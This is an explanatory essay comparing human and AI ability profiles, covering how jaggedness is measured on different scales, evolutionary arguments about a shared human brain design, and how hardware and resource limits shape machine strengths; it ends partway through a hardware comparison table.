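# Do AI systems have different strengths and scale differently from humans?

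## What is being claimed, and how a strength profile is measured

AI systems and people tend to do well at different things. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can recall more facts than any one person and still fail a puzzle that most adults find easy. The usual explanation is that people all have much the same kind of brain, while AI systems run on different hardware and learn by different methods, so nobody should expect their abilities to match human ones. Some writers also argue that no AI system will ever be better than people at everything, because any design that gains in one respect must lose in another.

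### Four claims in one argument

That argument contains four claims:

- human brains share a design;
- AI systems differ widely from one another;
- AI systems as a class differ from humans;
- no AI system can be better than humans at everything.

None of these claims follows from the others. Each could be true while the rest are false, though such a case may be far-fetched.

Each of the four claims could be true while the other three are false. If human brains shared a design, and engineers copied one into software and improved it evenly, the machines would all be alike, have a human pattern of abilities and beat people at everything. The only true claim would be that human brains share a design. If human brains and machines came in the same wide range of designs, and the best machines were ahead of everybody, the only true claim would be that AI systems differ widely from one another. If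 human brains varied but every machine was a near copy of one program that beat everyone at every task, by margins that matched no human pattern, the only true claim would be that AI systems differ from humans as a class. If people's varied brains already performed as well as any physical system can, so that a gain in one ability always meant a loss in another, and every machine matched the typical person, the only true claim would be that no machine could overtake people across the board.

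The separation matters when interpreting evidence. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, found nearly the same pattern of strengths in six systems from Google and OpenAI, whereas Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* reports patterns that vary with a model's size, reasoning method and family. Neither result settles whether machines resemble people. The claim about human brains also matters in practice. As Prunty and colleagues point out, employers test job candidates for the skills that set them apart because they assume every adult has the basic ones, an assumption they cannot make about an AI system.

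### Where two systems can differ

Hardware is the physical machinery that does the computing, such as nerve cells in a brain or graphics chips in a data centre. Architecture is the fixed plan of how a learning system's parts connect and how information flows through them, as distinct from what the system has learned. Today's LLMs use an architecture called the transformer, which is a network of simulated neurons. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* compares it to a tall building where text enters the bottom floor as numbers, and each floor transforms the numbers and passes them up.

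An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and the most important one here is the learning algorithm. During training, an LLM guesses the next word of a text. Back-propagation, the standard learning algorithm, then computes how much to adjust each connection to make the right word more probable next time. Training data is the material the system learns from. For an LLM, this is web pages, books and video transcripts.

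A learner's architecture and algorithm together give it an inductive bias, the assumptions it starts with before seeing any data, which make some patterns easier to learn than others. Given the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), a learner that can only fit straight lines will predict 8 for an input of 4. A learner that can fit any curve could predict almost any value, because infinitely many curves pass through those three points.

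The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, lists several such differences between brains and LLMs. They have different physical substrates and learning algorithms (nobody knows the brain's algorithm). A person learns continuously in a body, while an LLM starts each session from fixed weights. Karpathy puts most weight on the pressures that shape each kind of mind, which are survival in a tribe for people and the commercial reward for solving the user's problem or winning approval for LLMs. Karpathy also grants that LLMs are still connected to human life, because they learn from what people have made. The field uses its terms loosely, and Karpathy classes the transformer as "substrate", although it is an architecture under the definitions above.

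### Profiles in human units

A strength profile records how well one person or system does on each of several kinds of task, on a common scale. To build the scale, researchers need a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people, such as average adults or domain experts, on the same test as the AI system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for artificial general intelligence, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would do the same tasks as the AI system under the same conditions, and the system's score on each of ten mental faculties would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

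*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, uses standard deviations instead. A standard deviation measures how far people's scores typically fall from the human average. The machine's mark on a task is z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is its raw score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. If human scores follow a bell curve, a mark of 1 puts the machine above about 84% of people, a mark of 2 above about 98%, and a mark of −1 above about 16%.

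Here are four invented profiles in those units. The last column is the standard deviation of the four marks around their own mean.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Machine A | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.06 |
| Machine B | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.06 |
| Machine C | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.06 |

The person and Machine A have the same mean, and an employer who hired Machine A on the strength of that mean would be in for a surprise. The spread column measures jaggedness, which is how uneven a system's profile is when researchers score each task against human performance. (Real people are less even than this one. Morris and colleagues take groups as their baseline for that reason.)

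One participant dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Machine B dominates Machine A because it scores one point higher on every task, though their profiles have the same shape. Machine B does not dominate the person, who still scores higher on tasks 3 and 4. Machine C does dominate the person, even though its profile is as unlike a human one as Machine A's. A machine with an un-human profile can therefore dominate a person if its overall level is high enough.

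Level and shape also differ in how reliably they can be measured. Prunty and colleagues infer a system's abilities from which test items it passed, using a model in which success depends on ability minus difficulty. If they raise every ability by the same amount and lower the model's baseline constant to match, the predictions do not change. In a simulation of twenty test-takers with known abilities, estimates of shape correlated 0.92 with the true values under every version of the method. Estimates of level correlated 0.12 with the true values when each test-taker had a separate constant and 0.98 when all of them shared one.

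### What a general factor leaves out

People who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores between test-takers. Principal component analysis is a common tool for such summaries. It finds the weighted sums of test scores that capture the most variation between test-takers. AI models' scores show a similar pattern of correlations, but this does not by itself show that machine intelligence has the same structure as human intelligence.

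The example shows why that would be a mistake. Principal component analysis begins by subtracting the group's average on each test. For Machines A, B and C, this leaves −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67 on each of the four tasks, so a single component explains all of the variation between them. But the subtraction also removes the strengths and weaknesses the three machines have in common, because those are reflected in the averages. A group of machines can therefore have a perfect general factor whatever strength profile they share.

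The Yale Review observes that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. Prediction fails when it is based on experience with humans, which would lead nobody to expect a mark of 1 on one task after a 6 on another. Anyone who knew Machines A and B could still predict Machine C's result on task 4 from its result on task 1.

Gregory Lewis gives a similar account in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Human brains resemble one another, as do LLMs, so researchers can measure each group along a common axis, but the two axes correlate poorly. Lewis adds that humans are just the default frame of reference, and that a scientist who was a bat would find human vision astonishing and human biosonar atrocious.

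### Why unevenness depends on the scale

Calling one profile more uneven than another means comparing the sizes of gaps. That requires an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. When a test is only loosely connected to the ability behind it, the scores can still show who is better, but not by how much.

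Lizka Vaintrob had made a related argument in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, using FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points might reflect a real advance in mathematical skill, or it might equally mean that a model learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems. Vaintrob also doubts that there is any true way to rank a mind with excellent logic and a bad memory against one with bad logic and an excellent memory.

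More refined measures still depend on a choice of scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number, uses an assumed curve to convert percentages into units. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Lewis notes that other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Minutes are a real unit, but capability may not be proportional to them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, that one version change was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was a little more than one doubling.

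The choice alters strength profiles just as much. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose a logarithmic scale anchored to the whole world population. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do sits at level 1, one that one in a hundred can do sits at level 2, and so on. They have no test results for the whole world, so they ask an LLM to extrapolate from the groups that took the tests. The next table converts the scores of the person and Machine A to percentages and to rarity levels of this kind, assuming human scores follow a bell curve.

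| Scale | Person | Mean | Machine A | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 3, 2, −1, −2 | 0.5 |
| Percentage of people outperformed | 66, 69, 69, 73 | 69 | 99.9, 98, 16, 2 | 54 |
| Rarity level, base 10 | 0.46, 0.51, 0.51, 0.56 | 0.51 | 2.87, 1.64, 0.08, 0.01 | 1.15 |

Every row shows the same performances on a different scale. The person and Machine A are level on average in standard deviations, but the person is well ahead in percentages and the machine is well ahead in rarity. Machine A is more uneven than the person on all three scales, but how much more depends on the scale.

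Limits at the top of a scale also distort the measurement. Morris and colleagues clip each mark at 3 standard deviations so that one superhuman result doesn't dominate, then use the spread of the clipped marks as their jaggedness index. After clipping, Machine A's index stays at 2.06, while Machine B's drops to 1.79 and Machine C's to 0.83. Machine C would therefore look far smoother than Machine A, even though both have the same gaps between abilities.

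The tests' maximum scores also limit what the index can measure. In the worked example, which uses a mathematics contest marked out of 15 and a set of visual puzzles, the index falls from 1.50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. With the human averages used there, perfect scores on both tests would bring the index down to about 0.47, whatever else the system could do. The human baseline is also mixed, because contest entrants are far better at mathematics than the general public.

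Some comparisons depend only on which score is higher, so they hold under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. Two examples are domination and crossing, where a machine beats a person on one task and loses on another, as Machine A does in every row of the table. The claim that no machine can be better than humans at everything is therefore easier to state precisely than the claim that machines are more uneven than people.

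### Three positions

Karpathy's list of differences is an argument for the position that different designs produce different strength profiles. This position concerns the shape of a profile and implies nothing about its level, so someone who holds it can expect a machine like Machine C.

A second position is that every design's strengths come with weaknesses elsewhere. This trade-off can be described with the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that, for a given budget of energy, computing power or time, cannot improve on one task without getting worse on another. If human brains lie on that frontier, no machine with the same budget can match them on every task and beat them on at least one. A machine with a much larger budget might, and much of the disagreement is about whether the comparison should hold the budget fixed.

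The third position is that machines can surpass humans at every task. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes a camp that accepts today's jaggedness but expects it to stop mattering once AI is more capable than it needs to be at every task and human help becomes a hindrance, as happened in chess. This camp relies on scaling laws, formulas that describe how performance changes as a resource such as model size, data or computing time grows. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they take seriously the possibility that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning toward its weaknesses until none remained.

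## Whether humans share one brain design

The claim that human brains share a design rests mainly on an argument about genes. The obvious difficulty is that no two people, apart from identical twins, are genetically alike. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that people can differ in a huge number of genes and still have minds with the same parts. Stomachs, similarly, differ in size and shape but all work in the same way.

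### Why complex machinery should be universal

An adaptation is a feature that spread through a species because it helped its bearers, or their relatives, to reproduce. Some adaptations depend on a single gene, such as the ability of some adults to digest milk. A complex adaptation, such as the eye, has many parts that only work together, and Tooby and Cosmides estimate that each one involves hundreds or thousands of genes. They expect most mental abilities to be complex, partly because early AI programs needed elaborate built-in procedures just to move a few blocks around. That evidence is weaker now, since LLMs learn most of what they can do from data. But the rest of the argument still applies to whatever machinery people are born with.

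In sexual reproduction, a child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a combination that works well in a parent usually breaks up in the next generation. A gene that is useful only alongside ninety-nine others will be reliably useful only if almost everybody has those others.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried by one person in ten independently of the others. The chance that a given person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Of the people who carry one of the genes, only one in 100,000 also has the other five, so the adaptation barely helps any of the genes spread through natural selection. A person who has all six is also unlikely to pass the adaptation on. Someone with a single copy of each gene has a one-in-two chance of passing on each, and so a 1-in-64 chance of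 passing all six to a given child.

The odds improve only when each gene is common, and an adaptation with more genes needs each of them to be commoner still:

| Share of people who have each gene | Chance of having all 6 | Chance of having all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^100 |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | about 1 in 10^30 |
| 90% | 53% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 94% | 37% |

In Yudkowsky's account, a complex adaptation arises one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that improves on it becomes useful, and then a gene C that needs both. By the time the adaptation involves dozens of genes, every member of the species has some version of it, unless a mutation has broken it. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein's brain followed almost exactly the same plan as that of a "village idiot".

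A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objects that gene B can spread before gene A is nearly universal. If one person in five has A, then B helps a fifth of its carriers, and it can still spread as long as it doesn't harm the others. This is right for a pair of genes, but if B needs five other genes, each carried by one person in five, it helps only one carrier in 3,125. The objection therefore hardly matters for adaptations that need many genes.

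Tooby and Cosmides think people differ genetically as much as they do mainly because of disease. Germs adapt to the proteins they encounter most often, so people with rare proteins are safer, and sexual reproduction gives every child a new mixture. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites from the wooden house cannot live in the other two.

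Anthropology gives some support to the conclusion that humans share one brain design. *Human Universal*, a page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's post, cites Donald Brown's list of more than a hundred traits that anthropologists have found in every culture they have studied. Yudkowsky adds that people everywhere seem to show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions. These shared expressions are probably the better evidence. Every culture might have marriage or storytelling because people everywhere have similar problems, but it is harder to see why similar problems would lead everyone to show joy by smiling.

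### What can still vary

This reasoning is compatible with large differences between people. Tooby and Cosmides think recombination prevents some people from having a different complete design, with its own large set of genes, that others lack.

Mechanisms that everybody shares can still vary freely in degree. If everybody has a mechanism that controls aggression, some people may still become aggressive more easily. Tooby and Cosmides expect the same kind of variation in talents, perception, verbal skill and memory for different sorts of things. They suggest imagining that everyone started with an identical brain and then received 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places, along with a few larger ones. The microscopic lesions stand for ordinary genetic variety, and the larger ones for mutations or unlucky combinations of genes that disrupt the design.

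Men and women differ in sets of coordinated traits, but they carry nearly all the same genes. A gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between two developmental programs, and everybody has the genes for both. A genetic switch could in principle choose between personality types as well. Tooby and Cosmides expect this to be rare, because a person's circumstances are usually a better guide to which behaviour will succeed than a gene fixed at conception. The same inborn mechanism could make one person peaceful where others punish aggression, and another aggressive where passive people become victims.

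Some genetic variants also survive because they are useful only while they are rare. Predators learn to look for the most common colour of prey, which protects animals of a rarer colour until that colour becomes common. Aggressive and peaceful strategies can coexist within a species for a similar reason. Yudkowsky's post allows only sex differences as an exception to psychological unity, and several commenters correctly objected that this ignores such variants. Tooby and Cosmides's version is safer because it allows for single genes and switches.

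### The case for human diversity

In *Human Cognitive Diversity*, the philosopher of biology Ingo Brigandt (2025) rejects evolutionary psychology's "monomorphic mind", the idea that natural selection gave everyone the one best mind. Selection can maintain several strategies in the same population, as in sunfish, which have one kind of female and three kinds of male. Selection can also favour brains that adjust to their surroundings, and people keep changing those surroundings. When some groups took up cattle farming, genes for digesting milk in adulthood spread among them relatively quickly.

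This objection to Tooby and Cosmides only partly succeeds. Their argument depends on recombination and would hold even if there were no best mind, and they too think that one design can develop in different directions. They also accept that simple traits may have drifted apart a little between populations, although they cite estimates that 85% of human genetic variation is within local groups. Selection can produce large differences without new machinery. Dog breeds, many of them bred separately for only a few centuries, differ in temperament and trainability as well as size.

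Brigandt is more persuasive on culture. Psychologists long studied people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and assumed the results applied to everyone. According to work by Joseph Henrich that Brigandt discusses, such people are a minority of the world's population and are unusually individualistic, analytical and trusting of strangers. Henrich traces their psychology to centuries of church rules about marriage and family. If he is right, their brains could have developed differently under a different history.

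Brigandt also sides with the neurodiversity movement, which regards autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as part of normal human variation. That view is partly a claim about what society should value, so someone could accept it and still believe that autistic and non-autistic brains have the same parts, working at different settings.

Savants are a harder test of the idea that humans share one brain design, because they combine an outstanding skill, such as drawing from memory or naming the weekday of any date, with a serious disability in other areas. A savant's profile may well be as uneven as that of Machine A, the invented system whose marks range from 3 to −2. Less dramatic gaps can go unnoticed. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post mentions that perhaps 2% of people cannot recognise faces and that many of them have found ways to hide it. These cases show that human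 brains can produce very uneven profiles. They would be evidence of a second brain design only if savants had a large, coordinated set of genes that other people lacked, which recombination makes very unlikely.

### What brain scans find

Neuroscientists can compare brains directly by mapping functional networks, groups of regions whose activity rises and falls together. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* (Hermosillo, Moore and colleagues, 2024) maps these networks in more than 9,900 people. The networks lie in roughly the same places in everyone, but their exact layout varies greatly. To check that the variation was real, the researchers took the ten children with the longest clean recordings in one group, split each recording in half and mapped the halves separately. Two maps of the same child were clearly more alike than maps of different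 children.

Average brain maps look very different from individual ones. Hermosillo and colleagues mapped how often each point in the brain belonged to the frontoparietal network, which helps with planning and control, in two groups of about 3,000 children. The two groups' maps correlated at 0.9996. Two large samples from the same population will have nearly the same average however much their members vary, so this correlation is weak evidence that individuals share a common design.

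Individual differences can be large by the standards of brain anatomy. According to *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature*, an area that responds to places can lie up to 20 mm further forward in one person than in another. *Individual differences in the neural architecture in semantic processing* describes marked differences in anatomical connections and in the form of the cortex, and notes that a person's functional networks can be used to identify them. *Bayesian brain mapping* reports that the layout of these networks is partly heritable and helps to predict cognitive performance. *Individualized mapping of functional brain networks in older adulthood* found more idiosyncratic layouts in older adults than in young ones, which could reflect both accumulated experience and physical decline.

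Whether this counts against a shared design depends on how much detail a design includes. People have the same main networks in the same general places, but the size, borders and exact connections of those networks vary from person to person. No two human brains have exactly the same connections, unlike two LLMs with the same architecture, which differ only in the strengths of their connections.

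### The general factor and its causes

Test scores show how people's abilities vary together. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies. In every study, scores on different tests were correlated, and a general factor accounted for around 40% of the differences in performance, sometimes more. The rest came from broad abilities such as memory or verbal skill, skills specific to one test, and measurement error.

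The exact share depends on the tests and on who takes them. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* found 38.9% for four tests taken by 76,783 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* puts the usual human figure at about half, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40–60%.

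Nobody knows what causes the general factor. The most common interpretation is that people differ in some general property that affects all their thinking. But test scores could also correlate without any such property. In the sampling theory, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* traces to Godfrey Thomson and Edward Thorndike, every test draws on many basic mental processes, and scores on any two tests correlate because the tests share some of those processes.

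If people's strengths in the basic processes are unrelated, and each of ten tests draws on a random third of the processes, any two tests will correlate about 0.33. The largest principal component will then account for (1 + 9 × 0.33) / 10 of the variation, or about 40%. This matches Carroll's figure, even though the calculation assumes no general ability. A newer version of the theory by Kovacs and Conway adds executive processes that serve many different tasks, alongside processes that serve only one kind of task.

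A third theory, mutualism, holds that growth in one ability promotes growth in others during childhood. *Beyond Structure and Change* complicates all these accounts. It found that the general factor described differences between children but did not govern how each child developed, and that the interactions between mental processes changed as children grew up. A factor found by comparing people may therefore not correspond to anything that drives change within an individual.

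Researchers know more about the role of genes, though mostly in statistical terms. Heritability is the share of a group's variation in a trait that genetic differences account for. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* reports that twin studies estimate the heritability of cognitive ability at about 0.2 in infancy and 0.6 in adulthood. Common genetic variants account for much less, about 0.19 according to figures cited in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*. Some of the genetic effect may be indirect, because parents' genes influence the homes they raise their children in.

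Three studies in 2018, each with about 250,000 to 300,000 participants, found 148 to 205 regions of the genome linked to intelligence. Deary and colleagues explain that each variant has a tiny effect, and that scores calculated from these variants predicted only 4–7% of the variation in intelligence in new samples of people with European ancestry. In another analysis, a single genetic factor explained about 58% of the genetic variation across seven tests, which suggests that many of these variants affect several abilities at once. Brain size is also only weakly related to test scores, and a combination of structural brain measurements accounted for at most 18% of the differences in general intelligence among a group of 73-year-olds.

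We would expect many variants with tiny effects if people shared the same brain design with thousands of small disturbances in it. A large difference in design would more likely show up as a few genes with large effects. Studies of common variants have found none with large effects on intelligence.

### How wide the human range is

If human brains are so similar, people's abilities might be similar too. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, describes a view Yudkowsky has defended, that the village idiot and Einstein are very close together on a scale that includes animals and possible machines. On this view, the gap looks huge only because people are used to comparing themselves with one another. If building a mind at Einstein's level also takes only slightly more work than building one at the village idiot's level, an AI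 system that had reached the village idiot's level would soon pass Einstein's.

AI Impacts argues that the range of human performance is wide. In a 1957 study of laboratories, William Shockley found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Everyone in these groups was already skilled enough to work in the laboratory or enter the contest. AI Impacts admits that training and personality may explain some of the gap, so these figures are a poor measure of raw ability.

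If the range were narrow, machines should also have crossed it quickly. In board games they took decades:

| Game | Beginner level | Top human level or above | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and depend on Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when a player loses. A beginner has about 800 points, and the highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The program Rybka surpassed every human in 2006 with a rating of 2902. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in a match nine years earlier, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, so people had not been close to the limit of what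 is possible in chess.

Some of these dates are uncertain. The 1957 chess figure comes from a diagram with no stated source. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for early Go programs because they did not play in tournaments. The end date for draughts is generous to the program Chinook, which never beat the champion Marion Tinsley. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts) reports that they drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness.

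AI has crossed the human range at very different speeds on other tasks. According to AI Impacts (2020), AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the computer game StarCraft, but only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at image classification. Engineers built each of these systems for a single task, and AI Impacts says general intelligence may behave differently. The times also depend on how many people worked on each problem and how fast computers were improving. They are good evidence that AI does not always cross the human range quickly, but weaker evidence about how wide that range is.

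Yudkowsky and AI Impacts are partly measuring different things. Human brains can have similar designs and still differ widely in performance, as bodies do. Runners all have nearly the same kind of body, but the fastest run 100 metres in half the time mediocre runners take, and a mile in a quarter of the time.

AI Impacts suggests that similar brains differ in ability because of damage. New harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so the same machinery always works better in some people than in others. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this does not show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Similarly, a dead brain can have almost the same structure as a living one, but an engineer who had built a dead brain would not necessarily be close to building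 a living one. The width of the human range and the similarity of human brains therefore give little idea of how much work separates a mediocre AI system from an excellent one.

### Whether a shared design gives people similar profiles

A shared design would explain why nearly every adult can recognise a cat, follow a conversation and walk across a room. Beyond these basics, human profiles are less alike than the general factor might suggest. If that factor accounts for 40% of the variation in scores and affects every test equally, the other 60% is unevenness within people. A typical person's scores would then vary around their own mean by √0.6, or about 0.77 standard deviations, though some of this is measurement error. The invented person in the earlier table, with a spread of 0.07, was therefore far too even, but the invented machines, at 2.06, were still well over twice as uneven as a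 typical real person.

One person rarely outperforms another on every test, either. If two people are one standard deviation apart on the general factor, and everything else that affects their scores is independent, the one with less general ability will still do better on about 28% of tests. The other has only about a 4% chance of doing better on all of ten varied tests. Measurement error explains some of this but not all of it, because abilities outside the general factor also help predict results at school and work, as *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* argues.

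People's ability profiles may also become less even at higher levels of ability. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* cites several studies in which the general factor explained less of the variation among people of high ability. If that is right, experts' profiles vary more than average adults' do, and a single "expert profile" would describe experts less well than a single average profile describes average adults.

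The general factor and heritability both describe differences between people, so high values of either are compatible with a shared brain design but are not evidence for it. A feature that everyone has cannot explain why some people do better than others. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of the number of legs, which has a heritability of about zero because practically everyone is born with two, even though genes are responsible for legs. There is also evidence of a general factor in pigeons, whose brains are very unlike human ones, and in AI models.

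People also differ in what they have learned. Someone who never learns to read will fail every written test, whatever brain they have. A human baseline is therefore fairly stable for skills that almost everyone picks up, but for skills that take training it depends heavily on which people are tested. A chess program rated 2000 would usually beat an average player, rated about 1500, and would almost always lose to Carlsen.

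## What different hardware and different limits do to a machine's strengths

People may have similar abilities partly because they all face the same limits. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that human minds always work with limited time, computation and communication, and that much of what we call intelligence is a way of coping with these limits. A machine that escapes one of them has less need for the ability that copes with it, and may be good at other things instead. This is probably the best argument that different designs produce different strengths, because it predicts which strengths should differ.

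### Limited time and fast learning

Even a lifetime of study gives a person less than a million hours of experience, so people need inductive biases that let them learn a lot from little data. They also have to learn some things quickly, since someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would probably have been killed by one first. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied these biases, much as training on a huge dataset prepares a machine for later tasks. A short life also makes it sensible to explore while young and rely on existing knowledge later, because a discovery is more useful to someone who has longer to use it.

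Developers can usually get more data for a machine. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players, had several human lifetimes of simulated play. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Griffiths calculates that someone would have to talk without stopping for over 5,000 years to say that much. According to *Hostages* (2026), the largest models now train on about 10 trillion tokens, which would take roughly 127,000 years to say, while a person encounters between 100 million and a billion words by adulthood. (People also see, hear and touch things, so words are only part of their data.)

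Training on so much data gives machines very broad knowledge. A model can pick up a fact about medieval taxes or an obscure programming language because 10 trillion tokens include many things that most people never come across. A model with this much data has less need to learn from a handful of examples, but developers can teach it to do so by limiting its data as a human's is limited. In metalearning, a network practises on many small tasks, and an outer training process adjusts its starting weights until it can do well on a new task after a little learning. Griffiths compares the outer process to evolution and the learning on each task to a person's learning over a lifetime. On this account, fast learning comes from the problem a learner had to solve, so a machine that had to solve the same problem could also learn fast.

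### Limited computation and breaking problems into parts

Each person has one brain with fixed processing power, so thinking well includes deciding how much to think. Griffiths describes this with a theory called rational metareasoning, in which a thinker chooses the computation c that maximises

expected value of the best action found by c − cost of c.

Suppose a quick guess finds a route worth 10 points with no penalty for computation, while a full search finds a route worth 12 points but loses 5 for the computation it uses. The guess wins by 10 to 7. If the penalty were one-tenth as large, the search would win by 11.5 to 10. People and machines can therefore both act rationally on the same problem and still use different methods.

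The Rubik's cube is a real example. Any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but these solutions have so little structure that Griffiths describes them as a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves and aim for subgoals, such as finishing one side. A short booklet can explain the whole method.

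Griffiths infers that a machine with enough computing power would not need subgoals, and that this is why Go experts sometimes find a program's moves alien. That now looks too simple, because machines have limited computation too. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, far more than any computer could search. LLMs are also limited in how much computation they do for each token. Reasoning models are LLMs that write out a long series of thoughts before they answer, and the extra tokens give them more computation for a hard problem. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare this to the way people solve problems step by step. This supports Griffiths's theory that limits produce abilities, but it also means machines are less different from people than his examples suggest.

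### Limited communication, culture and copying

People cannot copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. Griffiths attributes language, teaching, writing and the division of labour to this limit, because they let a group know more than any member could learn alone. He compares culture to a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps many guesses at once, tests them against new data and replaces the bad ones with copies of the good ones. If each person has one belief and the young learn from whoever has been most successful, a society can reach conclusions that none of its members had enough data to reach alone.

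People share knowledge slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour of any kind, including speech and typing, conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. At that rate, it would take about 355 years to pass on the weights of a fairly small LLM, which has 7 billion weights and takes up about 14 gigabytes.

A computer can copy a model's weights in minutes. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, considers this the main advantage of digital machines. He points out that thousands of identical copies of a model can each study different data and then average their weight changes. Suppose three copies start with a weight at 0.50, and their data changes it by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average change is +0.02,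 so all three set the weight to 0.52, and each has learned something from data it never saw. Hinton believes this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

The brain computes in an analogue way, so its knowledge cannot be copied directly into another brain. Digital hardware stores numbers as exact strings of 0s and 1s, whereas analogue hardware uses physical quantities such as voltages. Analogue computing can use very little power because it exploits the quirks of each piece of hardware instead of using energy to suppress them. But the knowledge then works only on that hardware and is lost when the hardware fails. A new analogue system can learn from an older one by imitating its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

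Engineers who build analogue chips with current technology have run into Hinton's trade-off between saving energy and copying knowledge, though better calibration might reduce it. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) explains that these chips store weights as electrical conductances, which vary from device to device and may drift over time. A network tuned for one chip therefore loses accuracy on another. The same irregularities cause errors in back-propagation.

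Comparing one chatbot with one person exaggerates the gap, since humanity as a whole also knows thousands of times more than any individual. But a single machine has the advantage of being able to use all of that knowledge at once. A chemist who needs to know a point of patent law has to find a lawyer, while a chatbot has read about both subjects. Copying should therefore help machines most on tasks that combine knowledge from several fields, and less on problems that are hard for reasons other than missing information.

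### What the hardware favours

Most of the figures in the next table come from *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025). The figure for the speed of nerve signals comes from *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021), and the figure for the energy needed to fetch data comes from *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026).

| | Brain | Computer | Which tasks it helps |
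|---|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | at most thousands of times a second | billions of times a second | Computer: long calculations and searches |
| Signal speed | at most 120 metres a second | close to the speed of light | Computer: fast reactions, and work spread over many chips |
| Power | about 20 watts | hundreds of watts per chip | Brain: tasks in a moving body that carries its own energy |
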